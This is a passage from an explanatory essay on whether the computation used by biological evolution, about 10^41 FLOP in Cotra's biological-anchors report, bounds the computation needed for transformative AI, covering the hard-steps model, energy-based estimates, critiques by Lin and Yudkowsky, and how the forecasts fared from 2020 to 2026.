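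The paper also notes that researchers introduced the model in 1953, before Carter's work, to describe cancer. A tumour forms when a cell accumulates several rare mutations, which most cells never do in a lifetime. The model implies that cancer rates rise as a power of age, and researchers have confirmed this by comparing many patients. Carter's model can't be tested this way because we have data from only one planet.

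Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubted that any hard steps exist. *Science Advances* published the paper on 14 February 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine. The researchers examined the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. People consider these steps hard mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

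Mills and colleagues gave two other reasons why a step might appear only once. The first species to take it may have filled the niche or changed the environment so that no other species could repeat it. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the conditions in which life began. Or the step may have happened several times and left only one set of survivors. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestor of plants and algae. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of it. If these had died out a billion years ago, biologists would almost certainly be unable to tell from fossils that there had been a second origin.

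They also suggested that low oxygen caused the long delay, for which Carter could think of no reason. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so the Earth could not have supported us for the first 91 per cent of its history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, which was almost absent for the first half of Earth's history. On this view, humans arrived fairly soon after the Earth could support them, and the typical time for intelligence to evolve could be short.

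This undermines Carter's original argument, though Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the changes in the environment to have been likely. If the rise of oxygen was a matter of luck, there were hard steps in geology instead of biology. That would matter a great deal in the search for aliens but very little for recreating intelligence, because an engineer can start a simulation with as much oxygen as the animals need.

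In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson granted that each step might have waited for the right conditions, but he thought that Mills and colleagues had left two facts unexplained. The first is that the gaps between the major steps are roughly equal to one another and to the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which would be a remarkable coincidence if environmental change controlled them all. The second is that we see no alien civilizations. If intelligence usually evolves on planets like ours, their absence would mean that nearly all of the Great Filter lies ahead of us, a possibility Mills and colleagues did not discuss.

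The roughly equal gaps are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues accepted that the candidates are fairly evenly spaced, with gaps that average 840 million years and range from about 500 million to 1.4 billion. But under the hard-steps model, the gaps are equal only on average, and any single set of gaps is usually quite uneven. With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, all four gaps between them would be at least 500 million years only about 11 per cent of the time, so the real gaps are more regular than the model predicts. Researchers also chose the five candidates from a longer list of possible steps, and a different choice would give different gaps. The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is a better objection, but it does not show where the filter lies.

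Later papers have not settled the dispute. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the criticism by Mills and colleagues reduces the impact of Hanson's work on loud aliens. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) reports the alternative from Mills and colleagues but keeps the idea of a Great Filter.

Telescopes could provide better evidence by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on old planets similar to Earth. Such atmospheres should be common if Mills and colleagues are right, and rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step. As with life on Mars, our existence would not bias this evidence. But the evidence would concern steps that an engineer can skip, and finding oxygen would not show whether anything on the planet had evolved a brain.

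## Whether the evolution figure is an upper bound

People who cite 10^41 FLOP may mean it as an upper bound, an amount of computation that would be enough even if engineers found nothing better than rerunning natural selection. Or they may mean it as a best guess at how much computation engineers will need. Others may treat it as the middle of one scenario among several, as Cotra did.

These claims lead to different forecasts. On Cotra's projections, developers could almost afford 10^41 FLOP by 2100, so treating the figure as a best guess implies transformative AI around the end of the century, while treating it as a ceiling implies an earlier date, perhaps much earlier. Treating it as a scenario with a weight of 10 per cent has little effect on the forecast. Cotra's report does not support the best-guess reading, since she thought a thousandth of that amount would probably be enough.

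Her probabilities don't make 10^41 FLOP a firm upper bound either. She gave a 90 per cent chance that the evolution anchor or something requiring less computation would work, but she counted any training run that fell well within the anchor's distribution as a success for it. The median of that distribution is 10^41 FLOP, so half of the anchor's 10 per cent weight lies above that figure. Adding the 10 per cent chance that no anchor is high enough gives at least a 15 per cent chance that 10^41 FLOP would be too little.

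### Bounding and pinpointing

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended Cotra's method while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard. Her forecast treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous training run that finds a solution by trial and error, but he thought it was unlikely to arise that way. He expected narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and then become broader as researchers improved their designs. He also doubted that computation was the only obstacle, because developers must find a way for a system to practise the hardest tasks a huge number of times.

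He contrasted the method with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and combine them into a prediction. Cotra's method leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, so it can't identify the most likely year. He thought it could still show which probabilities are hard to defend, and he gave his own for three dates:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
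|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These are bounds on reasonable opinion, and someone else could draw them differently. Karnofsky said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would put the probability at 60 to 65 per cent, but he lowered it to 50 because he thought people who predict something so dramatic carry some burden of proof.

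The evolution figure matters most for 2100, when Karnofsky expected developers to be able to afford as many computations as all the animals in history had done. If the true upper bound were 10^45 computations, the cost of rerunning evolution in 2100 would rise from about $10 trillion to $100,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the world now produces in a year. Karnofsky's estimate would still have some support, because he also relied on 80 years of further research, but he could no longer say that a rerun would be affordable.

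Karnofsky also defended the method in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Yudkowsky argued that progress depends on breakthroughs in method, so a forecaster learns little by extrapolating from the methods of 2020. This is a strong objection to using the anchors as best guesses. But breakthroughs that reduce the computation needed for training would not undermine an anchor used as an upper bound, which is wrong only if training takes more computation than it allows.

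### How much computation sunlight allows

One way to test the upper bound is to estimate how much computation the Earth could have done with the energy it received. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about the temperature of the Earth's surface, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly, so their energy supply limits how much they can compute.

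Ege Erdil, a forecaster who has worked at Epoch AI, applied this principle to evolution, and Ahuja and Schmidt describe his steps. He began with the 4 × 10^24 joules that the Earth takes in from the Sun and radiates back to space each year. He then reduced the theoretical maximum to account for the inefficiency of real systems and the energy that evolution never used. The table shows the calculation with values from his ranges.

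| Step | Result for one year |
|---|---|
| Energy from the Sun | 4 × 10^24 joules |
| Divide by 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit | About 10^45 erasures |
| Allow 100 erasures for each FLOP | 10^43 FLOP |
| Assume that real systems are 10,000 times less efficient than the limit | 10^39 FLOP |
| Assume that a thousandth of the energy went into evolution | 10^36 FLOP |

Over a billion years this comes to 10^45 FLOP, Erdil's total. Other values from his ranges give totals from 10^43 to 10^46, all higher than Cotra's figure.

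The last two steps turn a physical limit into an estimate that depends on two guesses, each uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Without those steps, the total would be 10^52 FLOP, which is very safe as an upper limit but far too high to be useful.

The calculation also limits only what the Earth itself could have computed. Ahuja and Schmidt pointed out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process did. A falling stone uses very little energy, but a computer tracking all its atoms would use an enormous amount. A rerun of evolution that had to track every atom in people and their surroundings would take about 10^60 FLOP, a hundred million times more than the physical limit allows for the whole Earth. The energy limit is therefore an upper bound on the computation engineers would need only if they can ignore most of the physical detail.

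### Ahuja and Schmidt's lower figure

Ahuja and Schmidt thought Erdil's approach improved on counting worms but assumed too much efficiency. They replaced Landauer's limit with the rate at which people turn energy into computation. In one version they divided the power a human brain uses by the FLOP/s it performs, and in the other they used the energy in a person's whole diet. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight does less computation than the average joule a person eats, so the result should still be an upper bound.

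| Conversion | Upper bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6 × 10^46 | 6 × 10^41 |
| Energy used by the brain | 6 × 10^40 | 9 × 10^37 |
| Energy in the diet | 2 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^37 |

They suggested that people who accept the approach should replace 10^41 with about 2 × 10^40. They also warned that the work, on which they had spent about ten hours a week for two months, was an unpolished draft and might not be fully checked.

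The method they describe gives a much larger number. A brain uses about 20 watts, and at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s that is 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. A billion years of sunlight supplies 4 × 10^33 joules, enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP, which is about three million times their upper bound. The version based on diet has a gap of about the same size. They do not mention a discount of that size in their written explanation, and such a discount would contradict their reason for calling the result a bound, which was that they had counted all the sunlight.

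Some discount is reasonable, because animals can use only the energy that plants and algae capture, roughly a thousandth of the sunlight. That would lower the total to about 2 × 10^44 FLOP, close to Erdil's figure and to the 3 × 10^44 FLOP that Shulman and Bostrom's inputs imply for very simple neurons. Even this total would be generous, because it assumes that animals spent all of that energy on thinking.

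The weakest input is the speed of the brain. Ahuja and Schmidt noted that published estimates range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Across that range, the total for energy captured by plants runs from about 2 × 10^41 to about 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's worms depend on the same kind of estimate, since she assumed about one FLOP/s per synapse, so the energy method is not a fully independent check on her figure. But it does show that her worms could have found enough food, since running 10^25 FLOP/s at the brain's efficiency would take only about one part in 600,000 of the sunlight.

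### Counting what molecules did

Evolution acts on DNA, so some people count what cells do with it. Yampolskiy quotes a calculation by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, who took the number of cells alive at any time as 10^31, mostly bacteria, with about 10^6 letters of DNA each. If cells copy themselves every 10^6 seconds, or about every twelve days, they have done so about 10^11 times in three billion years:

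10^31 cells × 10^6 letters × 10^11 copies = 10^48 copying operations

Mahoney thought that including the work of reading DNA and building proteins would bring the total "closer to 10^50 operations". Another estimate in Yampolskiy's paper puts the DNA on Earth at 5 × 10^37 letters, which cells can read at about 30 letters a second. If cells read all of it constantly, they would do about 10^39 operations a second, or 10^56 in three billion years. Cells read only part of their DNA at any moment, and nobody knows how much, so 10^50 could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

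Mahoney also estimated that the world's computing power, which he put at 10^20 operations a second, would match the biosphere's roughly 10^33 by about 2080 if it grew tenfold every five years. But at that speed, rerunning evolution would take three billion years. Finishing in one year would require nearly ten more orders of magnitude of computing power, or almost another fifty years of growth at the same rate.

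Most of these operations took place in bacteria, so an engineer who starts with nervous systems can ignore them. The same method is more relevant to the worms behind Cotra's figure. A nematode has about a thousand cells, each with about 10^8 letters of DNA, so growing one takes about 10^11 copying operations. Its nervous system does only about 3 × 10^9 FLOP in a three-day generation. If an engineer had to simulate the copying of DNA in every cell, at one FLOP per letter, the total would rise about fortyfold, to 4 × 10^42 FLOP.

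However, a program needs to copy the DNA only once per worm, not once per cell. Making that copy, with a few mutations, takes about 10^8 operations and adds only a few per cent to the total. The count grows by many orders of magnitude only if the engineer also has to simulate the chemistry by which DNA builds a body. Whether that is necessary depends on how the engineer describes the brains that the search can produce.

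### The planets where evolution failed

These estimates all cover a single planet on which evolution produced intelligence. If each rerun has a chance *p* of success, an engineer would need 1/*p* attempts on average. If *p* is 1 per cent, 10^41 FLOP becomes 10^43. There is still a 37 per cent chance that a hundred attempts would all fail, and a 95 per cent chance of success takes about three hundred attempts, or 3 × 10^43 FLOP. If *p* is 1 in 10^1000, the average is 10^1041 FLOP, which is too large to be a useful upper bound.

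How much to correct for this depends on whether you accept SIA or SSA. Mark Xu, who summarised Shulman and Bostrom's paper in 2021, compared a world where intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten with one where it evolves on one in 10^1000. If you start with even odds between them and accept SIA, the upper bound rises only to 10^42 FLOP. If you accept SSA, with a large universe and a reference class of intelligent beings, there is still a 50 per cent chance that no achievable amount of computation is enough. Giving the two rules equal weight reduces that chance to 25 per cent.

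The correction is better expressed as the probability that the evolution figure is not an upper bound. Averaging the computation instead of the probabilities would be a mistake, because even a one-in-a-billion probability for the hard case would make the average 10^1032 FLOP, which is useless for planning.

Earth may also have been unlucky, so that intelligence took longer to evolve here than it usually does. That possibility can't offset the possibility that Earth was lucky. We know roughly how long evolution took, so bad luck would lower the requirement only modestly, but good luck could raise it without limit.

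### Erdil's correction

In 2022 Erdil asked whether this problem makes the evolution anchor worthless, since nobody can set a limit on how lucky the Earth was. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI (not the Carl Shulman who wrote with Bostrom), replied that running many searches in parallel and keeping the best result is much less useful than running one search for much longer. If he was right, an engineer would need less extra computation than the number of failed planets implies.

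According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil combined this point with Hanson's model of loud aliens, in which one expanding civilisation arises for every 10^20 planets in the median case. He concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. The hard-steps formula suggests why, since with *n* hard steps, a single run has to last 10^(20/*n*) times as long to make success 10^20 times as likely.

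| Hard steps | How much longer the run must last | Total, starting from 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 million times | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2 × 10^44 |
| 12 | 50 times | 5 × 10^42 |

Hanson estimated about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. Running 10^20 planets side by side would take 10^61 FLOP, so a longer run would take far less computation.

The saving requires more time. A run of 600 million simulated years could already take more than a century, and one 2,000 times as long would take more than 200,000 years. However, the table probably overstates the correction for a simulation that starts with neurons, because several of the hard steps may have come before neurons evolved.

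The correction also depends on knowing roughly how many planets fail for each one that succeeds. Hanson's model gives an estimate, but someone who rejects his explanation of why we see no alien civilizations has no other estimate to use.

Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed within the past 10 million years, and hard steps are typically hundreds of millions of years apart, then probably none of those abilities was a hard step. Like the limits on hard steps since the split from chimpanzees, this argument is good evidence against two recent hard steps but not against one.

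### Whether the search would include a brain

In April 2022, Jennifer Lin raised a different problem in her review of Cotra's report, and the review won a prize in a contest for criticism. Before a search can begin, someone has to choose the search space, which is the set of designs the search may consider. In nature, it contains every nervous system that DNA can build. An engineer has to specify one in software. According to the judges' summary in *A review of the bio anchors report*, Lin doubted that anyone knows how to specify a space that contains general intelligence and can also be searched efficiently.

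Ahuja and Schmidt quote her reasons for thinking that the networks of 2020 might not be such a space. Signals in the brain run forwards and backwards between regions in a complicated pattern. The rule for how the brain's activity changes from moment to moment also seems more complicated than an artificial network's. The brain's wiring changes during an animal's life, whereas programmers usually fix an artificial network's structure before training.

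A larger space of designs would be more likely to contain something like a brain, but much harder to search. Suppose a design has ten regions, and each region can either send signals to each of the others or not. There are 90 possible connections, so there are about 10^27 possible designs. If testing each one for a human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, testing them all would take about 10^51 FLOP. With thirty regions, there are about 10^262 designs. Lin suggested that a search through every option could set an upper bound, but the bound would be absurdly high, and no one knows how much less computation a cleverer search would need.

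An engineer could avoid choosing a search space by copying nature's and simulating genes that direct the growth of bodies. That space would certainly contain the human brain. But the program might have to simulate the chemistry of development, which would raise the requirement to the 10^50 or more operations of the molecular estimates. Cotra's figure assumes that the engineer has a description of nervous systems that is simple enough to simulate with little computation and rich enough to evolve into a human mind.

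The evolution figure estimates the computation used to search a space that included what makes brains work, so Lin's objection applies even if intelligence was easy to evolve. If the engineer's search space leaves that out, the search will fail whether it uses 10^41 FLOP or 10^51.

### Why Cotra gave only 10 per cent to needing more

Cotra thought such a failure possible but unlikely. She thought training might need more computation than her long-horizon anchor allowed if training methods got stuck on poor solutions when the space contained a good one, or if her estimates of the necessary size and experience were too low. She saw no strong reason to be confident of either. Simple training methods had already produced useful language models, and the systems of 2020 had abilities roughly in line with their size, which was well below that of a mouse's brain.

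She also argued that 10^41 FLOP leaves enormous room for error. It would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on far more data than existing trends suggested. At her estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, it equals the brain's computation over 10^17 lifetimes of 32 years each. Anyone who thinks this is too little must believe that even this much training, with methods already known to work on many tasks, would produce nothing transformative.

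This is a good reply to the worry that her numbers are somewhat too small, but a weaker reply to Lin, because extra size and practice don't help if the design can't represent the solution. Cotra acknowledged that her method would be of little use to someone who thought researchers probably couldn't make the methods of 2020 work, even with as much computation as evolution used.

In the comments on Lin's review, one reader described the dispute as a difference of intuitions. The reader summarised Lin as giving about a 50 per cent chance that the brain has some special ingredient outside the reach of current methods, and Cotra as giving 10 per cent. The reader thought even 5 per cent was generous, given the history of AI. Lin agreed with this description and added that as long as nobody can estimate how much the special ingredient matters, disagreement about it may outweigh all of Cotra's calculations.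 She hoped others would try to estimate it.

### When the ceiling holds

10^41 FLOP is an upper bound on the computation needed to rerun evolution only if engineers can start with something like the first nervous systems, ignore the chemistry inside cells, and simulate an environment that takes little computation compared with the brains. The search space must contain minds like ours, and the search must work at least as well as natural selection did. Evolution also must not have been very lucky after neurons appeared.

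If some of these conditions fail mildly, we can estimate how much the upper bound rises. Counting insects and allowing for energy-based estimates suggests a bound of about 10^45 FLOP. If one rerun in a hundred succeeds, the bound rises to 10^47. Both figures are easier to defend as upper bounds than 10^41, but on Cotra's projections neither would be affordable this century.

A forecaster cannot make such an adjustment if the search space is wrong or if evolution was extraordinarily lucky, and can only estimate how likely those possibilities are. Cotra assigned a 10 per cent probability to needing more computation than any of her anchors. That figure has to cover both possibilities, but she did not discuss luck among her reasons for choosing it. Anyone who shares Lin's view of the brain, or who accepts SSA and thinks that the last step to human intelligence may have been hard, should assign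 a considerably higher probability.

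## How the evolution anchor fared as a forecast, 2020 to 2026

Cotra's forecast gives a probability for every year, so events can count for or against it. Its best-known critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejected the method before there was much evidence to check the forecast against. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he argued that biological computation gives almost no information about when human-level AI will arrive. He wrote the essay as imagined conversations with several forecasters, including Moravec, Open Philanthropy, and an internet commenter who had put evolution's computation at about 10^43 operations.

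### Yudkowsky's objection

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody uses that figure to predict when AI will reach human level, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thought that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy. If he is right, there is no fixed ratio between a brain's operations and a computer's, and adding up the operations of every brain in evolutionary history does not provide one.

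The comparison with watts is a little unfair, because Cotra's figures already include a conversion. They estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate a nervous system. But a well-designed system might need far less computation than imitating biology would, and a badly designed one might fail with far more, so the objection is a strong reason not to treat the figures as best guesses.

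Yudkowsky held that when AGI arrives depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know, and how much computation AI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph, and he accused forecasters of studying it for that reason, like someone who looks for lost keys under the streetlight.

He did think that one could predict the direction of the error in the evolution estimate. He recalled dismissing the figure of 10^43 as absurdly large in about 2006. He had not foreseen that researchers would use gradient descent, but he expected them to find something that needed less computation than evolution, a method whose main attraction was that it required no idea of how to design a mind. To people who insisted on biological anchors, he suggested a scale running from evolution's computation down to that of a single brain. In 1960, the known route to AI that needed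 the least computation might have been an evolutionary tournament of 10^43 operations. Gradient descent had moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards that of a single brain, and he expected later discoveries to move it further. He offered this only as an improvement on a bad method. It does not show how fast the requirement falls, so it cannot produce a date.

Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median was thirty years away, which fit a joke he attributed to Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future.

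### The replies

In her report, Cotra had already said she expected that by the time developers could afford to train a transformative system by brute force, somebody would probably have built one, either that way or more cheaply. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and underestimated it in the long term, because researchers would probably have found other methods by then.

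Karnofsky's main reply was that the anchors work as soft upper bounds. He also defended Moravec, Yudkowsky's first example of failure. Yudkowsky said that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted strong AI in about 2010. Karnofsky thought that a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, for a technology nobody knew how to build, would look impressive if the technology arrived within a few decades of those dates. Commenters on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* pointed out that the book predicts human equivalence in forty years, which means 2028, so on their reading the forecast has not failed yet. Moravec's date of about 2010 was when he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power.

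Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, replied in the same discussion that he thought computation deserved the most attention, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour in AI research by only a few. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that a constant amount of labour still produces better algorithms every year. She asked whether old methods could match AlphaGo with more hardware alone.

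Paul Christiano described evidence from chess on whether hardware or software contributed more to progress. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. An entrant with a modern algorithm could have won that year using about a fiftieth of Fritz's computation, and an entrant with modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But adding hardware could not practically bring the old algorithms up to 2015 standards, and by that measure software mattered far more. Forecasting AI resembles the second case because the aim is a level of performance that no existing program has reached.

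*Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is subtitled "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". Alexander remarked that Yudkowsky offered few numbers of his own. The closest Yudkowsky came was a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan.

### How the dates moved

Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 and collected the later revisions. Cotra's personal median had moved to 2040 by 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of her model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI and put the measured growth rates into the model, which then gave a date of 2030.

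| Forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra's report (2020) | About 2050 |
| Cotra's personal view (2022) | 2040 |
| Davidson's model (2023) | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates (Crox, 2025) | 2030 |

Nothing has yet confirmed the 2030 date. Alexander supports it by pointing out that it matches what people in the field now expect, but forecasters who read one another can make the same mistake. The growth rates are better evidence, because researchers measured them.

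The key quantity is effective computation, the number of FLOP in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the training uses them. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year according to Epoch AI's data. The first figure in the middle column below is inferred from the other two.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
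|---|---|---|
| FLOP in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Better training methods account for about three-quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, so Cotra roughly predicted the boom in data centres. They left out the length of training runs, which also grew.

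Alexander wrote that in the model, about twelve orders of magnitude separate the systems of 2020 from human-level AI. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about 22 years, in 2042, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 12, in 2032. Both dates are close to the results of the full models.

### Why the efficiency estimate was wrong

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on progress in training methods than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow task with a clear benchmark but not for transformative AI.

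Halving every 16 months is about a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Using the paper's rate unchanged would have closed only about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. The rest of the gap came from her choice of evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that the measured speed of progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so few improvements were left to find, while the most capable systems still had plenty of room to improve.

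Yudkowsky had found a symptom of this error in 2021. He calculated that Cotra's rate implied that training had become about fifty times as efficient since 2006. If so, someone using 2006 methods and fifty times as much computation should be able to match any system of 2021. He found this unbelievable, since researchers in 2006 could barely train a network with more than a few layers. Of his three factors, the model was most wrong about the growth of knowledge, which he had called much harder to graph. But that growth has since been regular enough for Epoch AI to measure, so the model's poor estimate doesn't show that a better one was impossible.

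The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law, and mentioned progress in training methods almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, who had guessed in 2022 that training methods would improve faster than Cotra assumed, added that the model used fixed rates of improvement. It was therefore overconfident, because it allowed for uncertainty about how much computation AI needs but not about how fast prices and methods would change.

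If Cotra had given a one in five chance to growth as fast as Epoch AI later measured, and her model had then given a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, as Davidson's did, her overall chance by 2030 would have been roughly 16 per cent instead of 8. Her median would have moved by less, but her forecast would have given much more weight to the early dates that many forecasters now favour.

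Yudkowsky's prediction that forecast dates for AI would move earlier has held up better than his reason for it. He expected researchers to find a new paradigm, but Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, sees none so far. The nearest candidate he gives is letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which has lengthened the tasks that systems can complete since about 2024. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a weaker claim, that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone replaced it. It is too early to know whether that claim is right.

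### The evolution anchor's share

The evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to this error. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon network barely changes the result. This is because Cotra gave the three anchors below the medium-horizon one a combined weight of 35 per cent, and also gave a combined 35 per cent to the two above it and the possibility that no anchor is high enough. The median of the whole distribution therefore falls close to the middle of the medium-horizon range.

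Removing only the evolution anchor and sharing its weight among the others lowers the median by about half an order of magnitude, or about one year of growth at the forecast rate. This is approximate because the anchors overlap. The mistake about growth rates moved the date by more than a decade.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's median for it was 10^41. The error does not affect his conclusion, because the anchor is so far above the overall median that it has much the same effect at either value. He also agrees with ignoring every animal except nematodes as a rounding error, which is doubtful because insects probably did at least as much neural computation as nematodes.

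Faster progress in training methods would also do little to bring forward the date when the anchor's median becomes affordable, because Cotra capped the possible savings. If methods became 3.0 times as efficient each year, they would reach the cap of five orders of magnitude in about 2031 instead of 2053, but she projected that computation would not reach its lowest price until about 2070. Faster progress would still raise the probability of earlier dates, because some of the anchor's distribution lies well below the median.

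The cap was itself a guess. If methods kept improving threefold each year for twenty years, they would reduce the computation needed by more than nine orders of magnitude. Nobody has evidence about whether a search that began with the first nervous systems could become that much more efficient.

### 10^41 FLOP and the systems of 2026

Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor, according to Epoch AI. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still 14 orders less. No developer will close the remaining gap by spending more, because even at the lowest price Cotra projected, 10^23 FLOP per dollar, the anchor's 10^41 FLOP would cost a million trillion dollars.

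Cotra's figures are for 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to allow for later improvements. If training became three times as efficient each year, it was about 240 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020. Grok 4's training would then be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor and twelve orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

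The abilities of systems at this level are hard to summarise in one number. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues report that METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, at nearly five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In 2020 no language model could be relied on to finish a day's programming work.

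These systems have not had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so the anchor has not yet failed as a best guess, but it would if transformative AI arrived soon. If effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year from about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it would reach about 10^33 FLOP in 2030. If that were enough for transformative AI, the evolution anchor would have been too high by eight orders of magnitude, and the genome and medium-horizon anchors would have been close. The evolution anchor would still have been correct as an upper bound, but too loose to help forecasters much.

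### The case that they are not close to human level

People who doubt that current systems are near human-level intelligence have good evidence. METR's tasks mostly involve software, where a computer can often check the result, and a system that succeeds only half the time is less reliable than an employer would accept from a worker. Sarma and colleagues describe a scale based on psychological tests of ten mental abilities, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Performance was very uneven across abilities, with serious weaknesses in basic ones such as long-term memory. A system with gaps like these is not human-level AI in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, however well it scores elsewhere.

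Test scores may also exaggerate ability. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that developers' training data sometimes contains the test questions. They also report a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey predates most of the progress described here, and its first median was already 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. It is therefore weak evidence about 2026, but it shows how widely well-informed people disagreed.

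The speed of improvement counts against the sceptics more than the current level does. But a score that doubles in about two and a half years may level off, and current methods could turn out never to provide long-term memory. If so, Lin's suspicion that the brain has an ingredient missing from artificial networks would be correct, and more computation would not help.

### What they show about the argument from problem difficulty

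Progress since 2020 makes the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty much more likely. It gives less support to the premise that intelligence was non-hard for evolution, because current systems learn from human text. Even if Hard Intelligence is true and our ancestors reached human-level thinking by extraordinary luck, that text would still exist, and engineers could train networks to reproduce the reasoning in it. Success at learning from text is therefore about as likely under Hard Intelligence as under Non-hard Intelligence, unless Hard Intelligence means that even a learner with good examples needs a very rare kind of design.

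That last possibility matters because Hard Intelligence implies that workable algorithms are rare. Simple networks trained by gradient descent have learned a wide range of human skills, which would be surprising if almost no design could support them. This is some evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. The evidence would be far stronger if a system reached similar general ability without any human examples, just as some programs have mastered board games such as Go.

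The text is an advantage to an engineer who only wants to build AI, and every civilisation that tries to build AI will have records of its own thinking.

### How recent forecasts treat the anchor

Forecasters now seldom rely on evolution's computation, but still use much of the framework around it. According to a review by Sarma and colleagues, which language models drafted and people checked, forecasting models based on computation now give central estimates in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test these forecasting models against events, as they do in climate science and economics.

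Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses Cotra's method without the anchors. He enters his own probabilities for how much computation AI will need, informed by the biological figures but not tied to them. In an online discussion with Yudkowsky and others about Open Philanthropy's past forecasts, he recalled that years earlier he had changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought most likely and got a median of about 2030. One participant asked why he did not admit that intuition came first, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, although he found it hard to be sure of this, and that he now openly treats such models as tools for stating and refining his judgement.

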